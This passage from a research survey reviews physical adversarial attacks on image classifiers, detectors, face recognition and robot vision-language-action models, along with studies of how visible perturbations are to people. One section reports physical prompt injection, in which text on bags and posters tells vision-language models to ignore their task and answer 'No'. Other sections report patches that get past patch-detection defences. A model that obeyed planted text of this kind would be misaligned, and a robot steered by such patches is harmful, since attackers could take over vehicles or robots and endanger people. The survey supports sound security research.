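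They built two classifiers to attack. One recognised 17 common American road signs with 91% accuracy. The other used German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. In the laboratory test, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. To rule out errors caused by position alone, they counted a success only if the classifier gave the target label and had correctly recognised the clean sign from the same position.

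For the field test, the researchers drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, filmed it with a smartphone and classified every tenth frame. The target label was a speed limit of 45 for the American classifier and 80 for the German one.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success in the laboratory | Success from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign, with a subtle perturbation | American | 100% | 100% |
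| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti | American | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The laboratory percentages are based on few photographs. The 66.7% figure, for example, is 10 positions out of 15. The graffiti stickers failed at five positions, all within 10 feet of the sign, where the classifier usually still classified it as a stop sign. Some successes were narrow. From 5 feet and 15 degrees, the American classifier assigned the sign with ordinary stickers a probability of 0.39 of being a speed limit sign and 0.30 of being a stop sign.

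The poster is the most surprising result because it changed the sign subtly and still did at least as well as the stickers. Its perturbation covered the whole sign, which made up for its lower strength. The stickers had the practical advantage of going onto an existing sign, while the poster replaced the sign's whole face. When the researchers attacked a microwave oven, they chose a sticker partly because a whole new printed surface might raise suspicion. With the sticker on, a standard ImageNet classifier classified the microwave as a phone from nine of ten positions.

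These results are for classifiers, and the researchers cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the stickers produced the target label 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, although some wrong label appeared at least 90% of the time. A car's system would first have to find the sign in the whole scene, using an object detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported the result stated in its title. Eykholt and colleagues had left detectors outside the scope of their paper, but they report that a later version of their method fooled a detector called YOLO.

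The experiment therefore shows that a few stickers can keep working as distance and angle change, but not that a car would have driven through the junction. Knocking the sign over would have been a simpler way to attempt that.

### Must a physical attack be visible?

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) tested many researchers' assumption that a perturbation strong enough to work through a camera must be obvious to people. They used the small L∞ limits common in digital attacks. They printed six ImageNet photographs on an office laser printer, photographed the prints with a handheld phone and classified the resulting images with ResNet-50. The classifier recognised five of the six clean images, both in the original files and in the photographs of the prints.

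An ordinary digital attack lost much of its effect in printing. At a limit of 4/255, it caused the classifier to mislabel all six digital images, but the classifier labeled three of them correctly after the researchers printed and photographed them. The researchers then made printing part of the attack. At each step they printed the current version, photographed it and measured the classifier's error on the photograph. To choose the next change, they assumed that brightening a pixel in the file would brighten the same pixel in the photograph. This assumption gives the right direction for each change even when printing alters the amount, and projected gradient descent under an L∞ limit uses only the direction.

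| L∞ limit | Correct after printing, ordinary attack | Correct after printing, attack that learned from the prints |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 4/255 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 8/255 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 16/255 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The ordinary attack failed mainly because it did not account for how the printer and camera would change the image. Raising its perturbation limit from 4/255 to 16/255 prevented only one more correct answer, while using feedback from the prints prevented all three.

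The same team tested patches under small perturbation limits in CARLA, a driving simulator. They placed a rectangular screen showing a picture of city art in each of 20 street scenes and altered only that picture. They then scored an object detector on vehicles and pedestrians using average precision, which measures how well it finds objects without reporting false ones. The score was 43.29% with the unaltered artwork. It fell to 33.20% when the L∞ limit on the artwork was 2/255, to 17.12% at 4/255, to 4.22% at 8/255, and to zero with no limit on strength.

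An unlimited patch that did not use the simulator's real output lowered the score only to 38.73%, doing less damage than the faintest patch that used it. Here too, knowing how the patch would look on camera mattered more than the strength of its colours.

Brown and colleagues predicted that a toaster patch would make a detector report a toaster and leave the rest of the picture alone. These patches show that a patch can have wider effects, although the team trained them to cause as many errors as possible and not to produce one label. At 8/255, the number of objects the detector missed rose from 306 to 436, and the number it reported where there were none rose from 15 to 110.

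Physical attacks therefore do not always have to be visible, but these experiments favoured the attacker. Xu and colleagues had full access to the model and could run twelve rounds of correction for each limit, using the same printer and phone as in the attack. The paper lay flat, and printed markers let software straighten and crop each photograph. The team left robustness to changing surroundings for later work, suggesting that others combine the method with expectation over transformation. They also call the perturbations imperceptible but did not test this on people.

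The subtle stop-sign poster fills part of this gap, because it worked from many positions and from a moving car. Its attackers also had full access to the classifier, and they did not set a small L∞ limit or ask drivers whether they noticed the poster. The advantage of a visible patch is that it can work when the attacker knows less about the camera and the scene, so an attacker who can test on the real equipment has less need of one.

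### Patches against robots

Recent patch experiments have moved from changing image labels to changing robot actions. A vision-language-action model takes camera pictures and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. A wrong movement changes the next picture, so errors can build on each other. The model also runs without a person checking each picture, the situation Brown and colleagues had in mind.

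Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, put small, colourful patches in the camera's view of OpenVLA, an open model for robot arms. They tested it on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as moving a bowl to a plate, and placed the patches where they would not cover the robot or the objects. Their strongest patch made the robot fail every task, while the robot failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. Failures became more common as the patch grew from 3% to 10% of the image. The printed patch succeeded just over 43% of the time on a real arm, across 100 trials of three tasks.

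Newer models resist these patches better. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) used 50×50 patches in 224×224 images, covering 5% of the area. The attacker needed access only to the parts of the model that encode images and text. The failure rates in the table are averages over the four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Model | No patch | Random-noise patch | Adversarial patch |
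|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

The middle column matters because any unfamiliar object in view may confuse a robot. For OpenVLA, random noise accounts for more than a quarter of the increase in failures. The last two models also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and the researchers pasted a separate patch into each camera's picture. One printed sticker would not reliably appear in both views this way, so these two rows are weak evidence of how well a physical attack would work.

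Both teams noticed that their patches had come to resemble parts of a robot arm, though they hadn't designed them to. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose that this happens because a model has to find the robot's own arm in the picture before it can plan a movement, and a patch that looks enough like an arm to the model can take the arm's place. Even a plain picture of an arm raised one OpenVLA model's failure rate from 16% to 66.2%. Like the toaster patch, these patches imitate what the model has learned to look for.

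Fu and colleagues used this idea to make one patch, again 5% of the image, designed to work on models they had not trained it against. In simulation, it caused an average failure rate of 61.64% across 11 such models. Three were close relatives of OpenVLA, the model they trained it on, and failed almost every time. The other eight averaged 47.3%. Versions of UniVLA failed between 25% and 100% of the time, while versions of CronusVLA failed between 12% and 28% of the time, compared with 4% to 14% without a patch.

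Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, assumed that an attacker could watch only the beginning of a task. They used the first 30 frames to design a 42×42-pixel patch, about 3.5% of a 224×224 image, and left it in place for the rest of the task. With the patch, OpenVLA failed 73% to 91% of the time in simulation, depending on the type of task. The attacker still needed some information from inside the model.

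For the physical test, the team printed an 18×18 cm patch and mounted it in the workspace facing an overhead camera. The robot's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a tiger from one bowl to another. Each rate comes from 50 trials. Such large drops are unlikely to be chance, but the team compared the patch only with an empty workspace, so some of the effect may come from having any bright square in view. The patch also stayed in a fixed position facing the camera, so its viewing angle changed much less than that of the stop-sign stickers.

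Anyone standing beside that robot could see the patch and remove it, but whether this would stop the attack depends on how quickly they did it. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a 50×50 patch from a simulated robot's view at different times and let the robot continue with clean images. When they removed the patch as soon as it measurably affected the robot's movements, the robot completed 77.9% of the long tasks. When they removed it two seconds later, the robot completed only 36.2%, because by then it had moved itself or the objects into positions it could not recover from.

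The same delay with a random patch left 95.7% of tasks recoverable. When the robot was pushed off course by the same amount at each step but in random directions, it recovered 89.9% of the time, and when it was pushed steadily in one direction, it recovered 87.0% of the time. The damage therefore came from where the adversarial patch sent the robot, and not just from covering part of the picture or making the movements less accurate. The patches existed only in simulated images, and a real workspace may be more or less forgiving. But where a few seconds of wrong movement are enough to cause the damage, a patch can succeed before anyone reacts, even if everyone in the room can see it.

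## Can a patch be in plain view without arousing suspicion?

An attacker who does not want people to notice a patch and remove it can try to make it non-suspicious, by disguising it as something ordinary such as a flower or a pair of glasses, or imperceptible, so that nobody sees it at all. The attacker can also make the patch fainter so that it stands out less, but it may still be both visible and suspicious.

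### Glasses against face recognition

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed patterned spectacle frames that made face-recognition software misidentify the wearer. They wanted the attack to be "inconspicuous", meaning that people either cannot perceive it or take it for something natural. Heavy make-up and light-emitting glasses can also defeat face recognition, but bystanders notice them.

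The researchers also wanted the wearer to be able to deny fooling the system on purpose. Someone who wears the glasses in a shop to protect their privacy could plausibly blame the software for failing to recognise them. They may still be able to do so if a guard notices the glasses, because wearing odd glasses doesn't prove intent.

Three of the researchers wore the frames. When the goal was only to be misidentified, each succeeded at least 80% of the time. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. A white man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich 87.87% of the time and a South Asian woman passed as a Middle Eastern man 88% of the time, but a Middle Eastern man passed as the actor Clive Owen only 16.13% of the time. The team had full access to the software, and the two systems it trained for these tests could recognize only 10 and 143 people.

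The original frames followed simple rules, such as smooth transitions between neighbouring pixels. The team later tested frames of this kind on people in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019), and participants could tell the patterns from those of real glasses. The team also tried symmetrical and repeating patterns, with little success, partly because real glasses are not always symmetrical. They concluded that they could not write a formula for inconspicuousness and could only give a computer examples of it.

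The team used a generative adversarial network, which pairs a generator that makes images with a second network that tries to tell them from real ones. They trained the generator to produce frames that resembled real designs and also fooled the face-recognition system. The average impersonation success rate rose from 31% to about 70%, and the user study found that the new method could produce less conspicuous frames. The better disguise did not weaken the attack, although the methods also differed in other ways.

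Patterns on the face have had mixed results. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) collected 1,120 images of 20 people, with and without such patterns, in five poses and at two distances. The patterns made faces match less well, but not always enough to cause an error. Several participants reported that they could not unlock their phones by face. The experiment measured the effect on software, not whether a painted face would make passers-by suspicious.

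### Flowers and other ordinary pictures

In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues (2022) made patches that look like flowers. They trained a generator on 945 flower pictures from the web to turn any list of 128 numbers into a picture of a flower. They then kept the generator unchanged and searched for a list whose flower would fool the classifier. The generator had learned to make only flower-like pictures, so the search stayed among them.

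The researchers used only 100 images to find each patch. Four such patches produced the attacker's chosen label on 94% to 95% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. On a sample of 1,000 photographs, ordinary flowers of similar size only raised the rate of errors of any kind from 21.1% to 30.5%. When the researchers printed adversarial flowers and filmed them with a phone, more than 90% of the frames received the chosen label.

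Doan and colleagues also ran two surveys of 250 people each, asking which pictures looked natural. In one, their flower patches scored 90.0%, compared with 12.0% for patches made by Brown and colleagues' method and 0.4% for LaVAN patches. In the other, the flower patches scored 89.6% and real flower photographs scored 97.2%. These results are good evidence that the patches look like flowers, but weaker evidence that they would escape suspicion, because participants judged the patches without a surrounding scene. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-looking flower can still look out of place on a stop sign.

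The main drawback of the flower disguise is that the patch must be larger. The flowers had to cover about 10% of the image to work well, while patches that didn't need to look natural produced the chosen label 98% of the time when covering only 2%. A patch covering 10% of an image is about 2.2 times as wide as one covering 2%. If both thresholds carried over to printed patches, a flower would stop working at less than half the distance of an unnatural patch of the same physical size.

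The disguise also helped against one kind of defence. A classifier trained to resist noise-like patches was right 80% of the time when attacked with one, but only 14% of the time when attacked with a flower patch of the same size.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* applies a similar idea to robots. Its method, DURA, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that makes a picture by removing noise in steps. DURA adds some noise to an ordinary picture and uses the model to remove it. After each step, it adjusts the picture to push the robot towards an action the attacker has chosen, such as standing still. It also repeatedly pulls the picture back towards what it would have become without the attack.

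An attacker without access to the model's internals can still make these adjustments by submitting many slightly different patches and comparing the robot's responses. The table gives average failure rates in simulation.

| Patch in view | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary picture | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| DURA, full access to the model | 100% | 100% |
| DURA, access to the model's actions only | 79.3% or 86.0% | 100% |

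The lower of the two OpenVLA figures is for patches designed on a model trained with recordings of real robots. Even without any attack, the ordinary picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 percentage points.

For an attacker with full access, making the patch look natural did not measurably reduce its effectiveness. DURA did at least as well as every noise-like patch in the comparison, and on π0-FAST it caused failures every time, compared with 58% for a noise-like patch. On OpenVLA, DURA caused failures 77% of the time when the patch covered 2% of the image and 99% of the time at 5%. The flowers needed more space, but they had to produce one particular label, whereas any failed task counts as a success for DURA.

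With access only to the robot's actions, DURA did much better than a noise-like attack that used the same number of queries (86.0% compared with 42.3%), perhaps because searching among natural-looking pictures is easier than searching among all possible patterns. The search still took about 205,000 queries per patch at the default setting, and the robot's owner might notice those queries long before anyone noticed the patch.

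The team also tried a printed patch on a real robot arm that was putting bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it and stopped again when they put it back. This shows control over the robot in one task but gives no success rate.

The evidence that these patches look natural comes from six computed scores rather than human judgments. Three of the scores measure either how much the patch changes the scene or how sharply its edge stands out. A real postcard left on the table would also do badly on these three, although nobody would think it strange.

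### Fainter patches

Larger patches work better but are easier to notice. Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, found that the attack's success rate dropped sharply once a patch's side was shorter than about 30% of the image's. They therefore made large patches that were partly transparent. The mask M, which is either 0 or 1 at each pixel in an ordinary patch attack, could take any value from 0 to 1 in theirs, setting the patch's opacity at that pixel. At an opacity of 0.3, for example, most of the image still shows through. They optimised the colours and opacities together, with a penalty for high opacity, and called the patch's average opacity its "obtrusiveness".

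They then compared each semi-transparent patch with a smaller, opaque patch that had the same obtrusiveness score. Their formula divides the total opacity by the patch's own area, which would give every opaque patch a score of 1. The comparison makes sense only if the total is divided by the area of the whole image. *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021) plots scores of roughly 0.04 to 0.16 for these patches, which fits this reading. Calculated this way, a patch half as wide as the image with an average opacity of 0.36 would score 0.09 (0.25 × 0.36), the same as an opaque patch 30% as wide as the image.

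At equal scores, the larger, fainter patches generally fooled the classifier more often, whether the target label was easy, moderately hard or very hard to produce.

Patches with equal scores may not be equally noticeable. Fendley and colleagues say they had not tied obtrusiveness to a true perceptual measure and would need to before claiming that a patch could go unnoticed by people. A large, faint pattern across someone's face may attract more attention than a small, opaque sticker in a corner. The score also ignores the background, although a faint pattern is easier to see against clear sky than against gravel. The team blended the patches into image files, so a printed version would have to reproduce their opacities on transparent material.

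### A patch that people miss

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, took account of the background. Their invisible adversarial patch goes where the classifier is sensitive and the eye is not. The attack tries every possible position for the patch and chooses the one with the highest value of

Σ Jᵢ / Sᵢ,

where the sum runs over the pixels the patch would cover. Jᵢ measures how much that part of the image contributes to the classifier's correct answer, and Sᵢ estimates how easily a person would notice a change there. Sᵢ is low in busy textures such as fur or leaves, and high in smooth areas. It is also high along horizontal and vertical edges, because the estimate uses whichever is smaller, the variation across the pixel or the variation up and down.

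The patch starts as an exact copy of the pixels underneath, and the attack then alters it step by step. It penalises changes where people would notice them, and it multiplies a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor. A brown pixel with values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 might become 0.72, 0.36 and 0.12, a lighter shade of the same brown. The attack has no perturbation limit. With patches covering 14% of the image, it made four ImageNet classifiers label the image "toaster" more than 99% of the time.

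Dutta and Zhang tested the patches on 28 people with a background in machine learning, 82% of whom were familiar with adversarial examples. Each participant saw 20 pairs of images, each containing an original and an attacked version, and could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither was adversarial. Participants correctly identified the attacked image in 4.2% of the IAP pairs, compared with 94.5% of the pairs that used a baseline patch with an L∞ limit of 16/255.

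The test was demanding because participants saw the original beside the attacked image, and an attacker's victims would rarely have both. The participants were also better prepared than most people to find an attack. But they could answer "both clean" when they were unsure, so some may have suspected the right image without choosing it. They easily spotted the baseline patch, which had a strict limit on how much each pixel could change, but usually missed the patch with no such limit. The location of the changes and the way they treated colour mattered more than their maximum size.

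IAP also got past software designed to find and neutralise patches. The table shows how often the classifier still gave the attacker's label after each defence processed the image.

| Defence | Opaque patch of Brown and colleagues | Baseline patch, limit 16/255 | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8% | 68.2% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| SAC | 2.7% | 11.6% | 100% |
| DW | 1.4% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
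| DIFFender | 35.5% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 92.1% | 98.6% |

The baseline patch, which people spotted 94.5% of the time, still beat three of the defences more than 90% of the time. Hiding a patch from people is therefore a different problem from hiding it from these defences, many of which look for the strong, eye-catching patterns of earlier patches. Dutta and Zhang found that the area the classifier relied on most was centred outside the patch in about 70% of attacked images. IAP therefore does not fit well with Brown and colleagues' earlier suggestion that a patch works by becoming the most salient thing in the image.

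The researchers made the patches before applying the defences and did not tailor them to any defence. An attacker who knew which defence was in use might do even better.

Shrinking an IAP patch makes it both less effective and easier to see. Its success rate fell from 99.4% when it covered 14% of the image to 72.2% when it covered 2%. A larger IAP patch is less visible because it can spread its changes over more pixels, unlike a toaster sticker, which becomes more visible as it grows.

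The greater drawback is that the attacker has to edit the image file. Each patch copies and alters the pixels of one particular image, so it would not blend into a different one. For a physical test, Dutta and Zhang started from a picture of a sticker instead. The printed patches caused some wrong answer 70% of the time in tests on five images of each of five kinds of object. Anyone could see those stickers, so the disguise again depended on their looking ordinary.

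### Instructions that people can read

A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, may follow written instructions that appear in them. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, put such instructions on paper bags, books, screens and posters. Typically, they addressed the model by name and told it to ignore its task and answer "No". In a small demonstration, they told four models to assume that their name was Nova. All four ignored an instruction addressed to Bob and followed one addressed to Nova.

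Ling and colleagues generated many wordings, chose the one that a model could read most accurately and placed it where a model's attention was likely to fall. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained the word the attacker wanted. In simulated streets and buildings, the success rate reached 98% on several of the ten models but was only 16% to 35% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a real vehicle with a camera, it ranged from 80% to 98% across six models doing navigation tasks. These models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

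The experiments suggest that an attacker could not make the writing so small that only the machine could read it. Ten volunteers rated how legible the text was in the pictures, on a scale where 5 was the clearest.

| Distance from the camera | Success across six models | Legibility to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 81–99% | 5 |
| 3 metres | 50–89% | 4 |
| 5 metres | 5–36% | 2 |

Rotating the text by 45 degrees in simulation cut the attack's success rate to between 34% and 65%, but volunteers still gave the text the top rating for legibility. Because people can read the message, the disguise depends on their thinking it isn't meant for them, or not reading the bag at all. Ling and colleagues call the attack stealthy, but they asked volunteers only about legibility, not whether a bag that tells Nova to stop would make them suspicious.

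Writing the text in a language that bystanders cannot read might make it less suspicious, but how much this reduces the attack's success depends on the model. Changing the text from English to Chinese reduced the success rate from 95% to 88% on GPT-4o and from 98% to 19% on GPT-4 Turbo.

Masking all text in the camera's view stopped the attack most effectively, but it also removed signs that a navigation system may need. Masking only certain keywords kept more of the signs but let more attacks through, because an instruction to stop may contain no obviously malicious words.

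### What each disguise costs

The main costs are different for each method, and so are the questions that researchers put to people.

| Disguise | Main cost to the attacker | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Spectacle frames | Success varies greatly with the wearer and the target | Whether the patterns looked like those of real glasses |
| Flower patches | About 10% of the image, compared with 2% for an undisguised patch | Whether a patch on its own looked natural |
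| DURA patches | About 205,000 queries without access to the model's internals | Nothing |
| Semi-transparent patches | A larger area, and opacities that are harder to print | Nothing |
| IAP | A new patch for every image, and access to the image file | Which of two images was adversarial |
| Written instructions | Text large enough for people to read | Whether the text was legible |

None of these tests measured how unsuspecting people react to the object in a real scene. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Participants who know they are judging images look more carefully than passers-by, so the tests may exaggerate how often people would notice. But they may also understate it, because a passer-by sees the surroundings too and may wonder why there is a flower on a stop sign.

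## How small must a change to an image be before people miss it?

Whether people notice a change to an image depends on its pattern and location as well as its size, so no single ε marks the threshold. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, provide a rough guide for faint noise spread over a whole photograph. They showed people an original and an attacked version one after the other. People called the two different 11% of the time at an L∞ limit of 4/255 and 39% of the time at 8/255. Other kinds of change can be many times larger by the same measure before anyone notices.

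### Why one limit does not fit every change

Suppose an image consists of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting the image one pixel to the side turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. This change is as large as possible under L0, L2 or L∞, yet a viewer sees the same stripes.

Ordinary photographs show a similar but less extreme effect. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured 32×32 pictures of a dog and a horse that other researchers had slightly shifted and rotated to fool a classifier. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each picture had changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 on a 0-to-1 scale. An L∞ limit of 8/255 would have to be almost 28 times as high to allow these pictures, although they still look much like the originals.

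A change with a small norm can also greatly alter what people see. Borji points out that removing a few important edges may change a picture's appearance a great deal while keeping it close to the original in Lp distance, and that two images from different categories can be very close by that measure.

Visibility also depends on the background, so Dutta and Zhang steered their invisible patches from smooth areas towards busy textures. Noise of 8/255 is hard to see where neighbouring pixels already differ by 50/255.

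*Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) replaces the Lp norm with a distance that accounts for how sensitive people are to changes in each pixel. By this measure, its attack changed CIFAR-10 images by an average of 51.98, compared with 92.25 for an older attack, JSMA. But the comparison favours the new attack, which was built around this distance, and it doesn't measure how many people would notice either attack.

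### Equal limits, different pictures

Sharif and colleagues tested whether two images always look alike when the norm of the difference between them is small. They showed 399 people in the United States 25 small pictures each, either handwritten digits from MNIST or objects from CIFAR-10. Participants chose the best of ten labels for each picture.

Some participants saw unaltered pictures, some saw pictures altered to fool only a classifier, and the rest saw pictures altered to fool both a classifier and people. The two kinds of alteration were the same size under L2 and L∞, and about the same size under L0. The table shows how often people chose the correct label.

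| Measure and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the classifier | Altered to fool both |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4% to 5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 (objects) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 (objects) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digits show the problem most clearly. A member of the team changed an average of about 35 of each digit's 784 pixels by hand in a graphics program, checking the classifier's answer along the way. That is enough to close a gap or add a stroke. People who saw these digits nearly always gave the wrong answer, yet they rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5, so they were not just confused.

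For the objects, software made both kinds of alteration using the structural similarity (SSIM) score, which compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. The software adjusted the perturbation to produce a high SSIM score for one group and a low score for the other.

These results cast doubt on whether the limit serves its original purpose of ensuring that an image's correct label stays correct. But the limits for the objects were large. An L∞ limit of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and an L2 size of 6 on a CIFAR-10 picture means a typical change of about 28/255 per value. Even the L∞ perturbations not meant to mislead people lowered human accuracy from 91% to 79%. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people, but might also prevent some attacks on the classifier.

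The experiment also could not detect a change that people noticed but that left the object recognisable.

### The point at which people notice

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for the smallest change people could detect. They had surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used an Lp norm on pixels. About half of those 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed, without giving evidence, that the norm matched human perception.

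Participants started from an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, each 299×299 pixels. They used the arrow keys to strengthen or weaken a perturbation one step at a time, and submitted the picture when the change became just noticeable. Four extra trials, in which a very noisy picture suddenly appeared, tested whether they were paying attention, and 42 of the 68 participants passed all four.

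Most of the perturbations moved a chosen set of values towards the middle of the 0-to-255 scale, all by the same amount. If s values change by a steps each, the perturbation's size is

‖δ‖p = a · s^(1/p).

This allowed the researchers to test every Lp norm at once, because two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount, a, have the same size under all of them. If any Lp norm matched perception, people would notice both perturbations at the same value of a.

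People noticed changes to 288 red values scattered over the cat picture at a median of 62 steps, but they noticed changes to 288 red values around the cat's eyes at a median of 37, probably because people look at the eyes first.

The table gives the medians for four perturbations of the panda picture. The L2 and L3 sizes follow from the formula, where L3 is the norm with p = 3.

| Change to the panda picture | Values changed | Steps when noticed (L∞) | L2 | L3 |
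|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered dots, red only | 288 | 57.5 | 976 | 380 |
| Scattered dots, all three colours | 288 | 31 | 526 | 205 |
| Central box, 101×101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 | 1,050 | 188 |
| Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 4,920 | 613 |

If a norm matched human perception, its value would be the same in every row. The largest value is more than nine times the smallest under L∞ and L2, and about three times the smallest under L3. This fits the researchers' finding that L3 came closest to the human data overall, though even L3 is a poor match.

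The last two rows are the most surprising because a change to the whole picture had to be stronger than a change to the box before people noticed it, even though it affected nearly nine times as many values. It was therefore larger under every norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the box's edge stood out against the black and white panda. A change to the whole picture has no such edge and only makes the picture look slightly faded.

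Adversarial noise was easier to see than fading. On the macaw picture, noise from projected gradient descent became noticeable at an L2 size of about 1,049, a typical change of only about 2 steps per pixel value, while fading became noticeable only at 4,402. On the panda picture, noise from the fast gradient sign method became noticeable at an average change of about 4 steps per pixel value.

These thresholds are low partly because participants knew a change was coming and could switch back and forth between the two versions. Someone who sees only the attacked image and has no reason to suspect it would probably miss stronger noise.

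Some alternatives to Lp norms also failed. Sen and colleagues found that SSIM gave different scores to pictures that people had judged just noticeably different. In examples from Sharif and colleagues, pictures of two different animals had an SSIM of 0.89, while one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it had an SSIM of only 0.77. The shifted and rotated horse scored 0.36 against its original.

Sen and colleagues also measured the distance between two images in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, the classifier they had used to make the adversarial noise. At the point where people noticed the change in the macaw picture, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for adversarial noise. This is a hard test for the measure, because an attack on a network is likely to cause unusually large changes inside that network. A different network might have given closer distances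 for the two kinds of change.

### Comparing images inside a network

In 2018, Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), now a widely used measure of the distance between two images. It runs both images through an image classifier and compares their activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) at several layers, rather than the classifier's final answers. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers to larger patterns.

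At each position in a layer, the network produces a list of activations, one for each feature it detects. LPIPS first scales every list to a length of 1. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the distance depends on the balance between features and not on their overall strength. LPIPS then adds up the squared differences between the two images' lists at every position and divides by the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.

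In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the distance between images x₁ and x₂ is

d(x₁, x₂) = √( Σₗ (1 / wₗhₗ) Σᵢ ‖ĝₗᵢ(x₁) − ĝₗᵢ(x₂)‖² ).

Here ĝₗᵢ is the scaled list at position i of layer l, and wₗ and hₗ are that layer's width and height. The original version also gives each feature a weight learned from people's judgments of which images look alike. Laidlaw and colleagues left these weights out because the distance works well without them and learning them would have required a set of human judgments.

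Researchers testing LPIPS collected about 14,000 judgments of 2,800 pairs of images. Each participant saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image for a second, and answered "same" or "different". The attacks included L2 and L∞ noise, shape distortions and colour changes. Some pairs were identical, and participants called 4.1% of these different.

That false-alarm rate helps interpret the results for L∞ noise. If people who see no difference still answer "different" 4.1% of the time, and the share of "different" answers is p, then the share of pairs in which someone noticed the change is (p − 0.041) / (1 − 0.041).

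| L∞ limit | Pairs called different | Estimated share noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 7% | 3% |
| 4/255 | 11% | 7% |
| 8/255 | 39% | 36% |

Doubling the limit from 4/255 to 8/255 made the change about five times as likely to be noticed. People can therefore notice changes within the usual limit of 8/255, at least when they have just seen the original. The researchers made this noise to fool classifiers they had trained to resist it, and noise that fools an ordinary classifier may look different.

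LPIPS agreed well with these judgments. When the researchers used AlexNet to calculate the distance, an attack's average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. AlexNet, from 2012, did slightly better than ResNet-50, a later and more accurate classifier. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS matched people's judgments better than L2 did.

The correlation of 0.94 describes averages for whole attacks, each at three strengths. It doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether someone will notice the change in a single image. Averaging removes much of the variation between images, so the correlation for single images could be much lower.

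An LPIPS limit does not determine how visible an attack will be, which matters to anyone who wants to use one in place of an L∞ limit. In the same study, Laidlaw and colleagues designed two attacks that stayed within an LPIPS limit of 0.5, but people called 9% of the pairs different for one attack and 27% for the other. Part of this gap may arise because one attack stayed further inside the limit.

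An LPIPS limit can still help an attacker. The more visible of those two attacks succeeded 98.4% of the time, while L∞ noise at 8/255 succeeded 55.7% of the time and was noticed more often (39%). The comparison is only approximate because each attack faced a classifier trained to resist that kind of attack.

### Fooling the measure

Because LPIPS relies on a neural network, an attacker can fool it too. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 sets of three images, each containing a reference and two distorted versions of it. Everyone asked about a set had agreed on which version looked more like the reference. Ghildyal and Liu altered that version slightly until the measure ranked it as less similar to the reference than the other version.

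They first used the fast gradient sign method, raising ε in steps of 0.0001 until the ranking flipped. They also used projected gradient descent and an attack that changes a single pixel. Every measure they tested, including SSIM and newer measures based on neural networks, was vulnerable to these common attacks. An attacker may not need access to a measure to fool it, because images made to fool LPIPS could also fool other measures.

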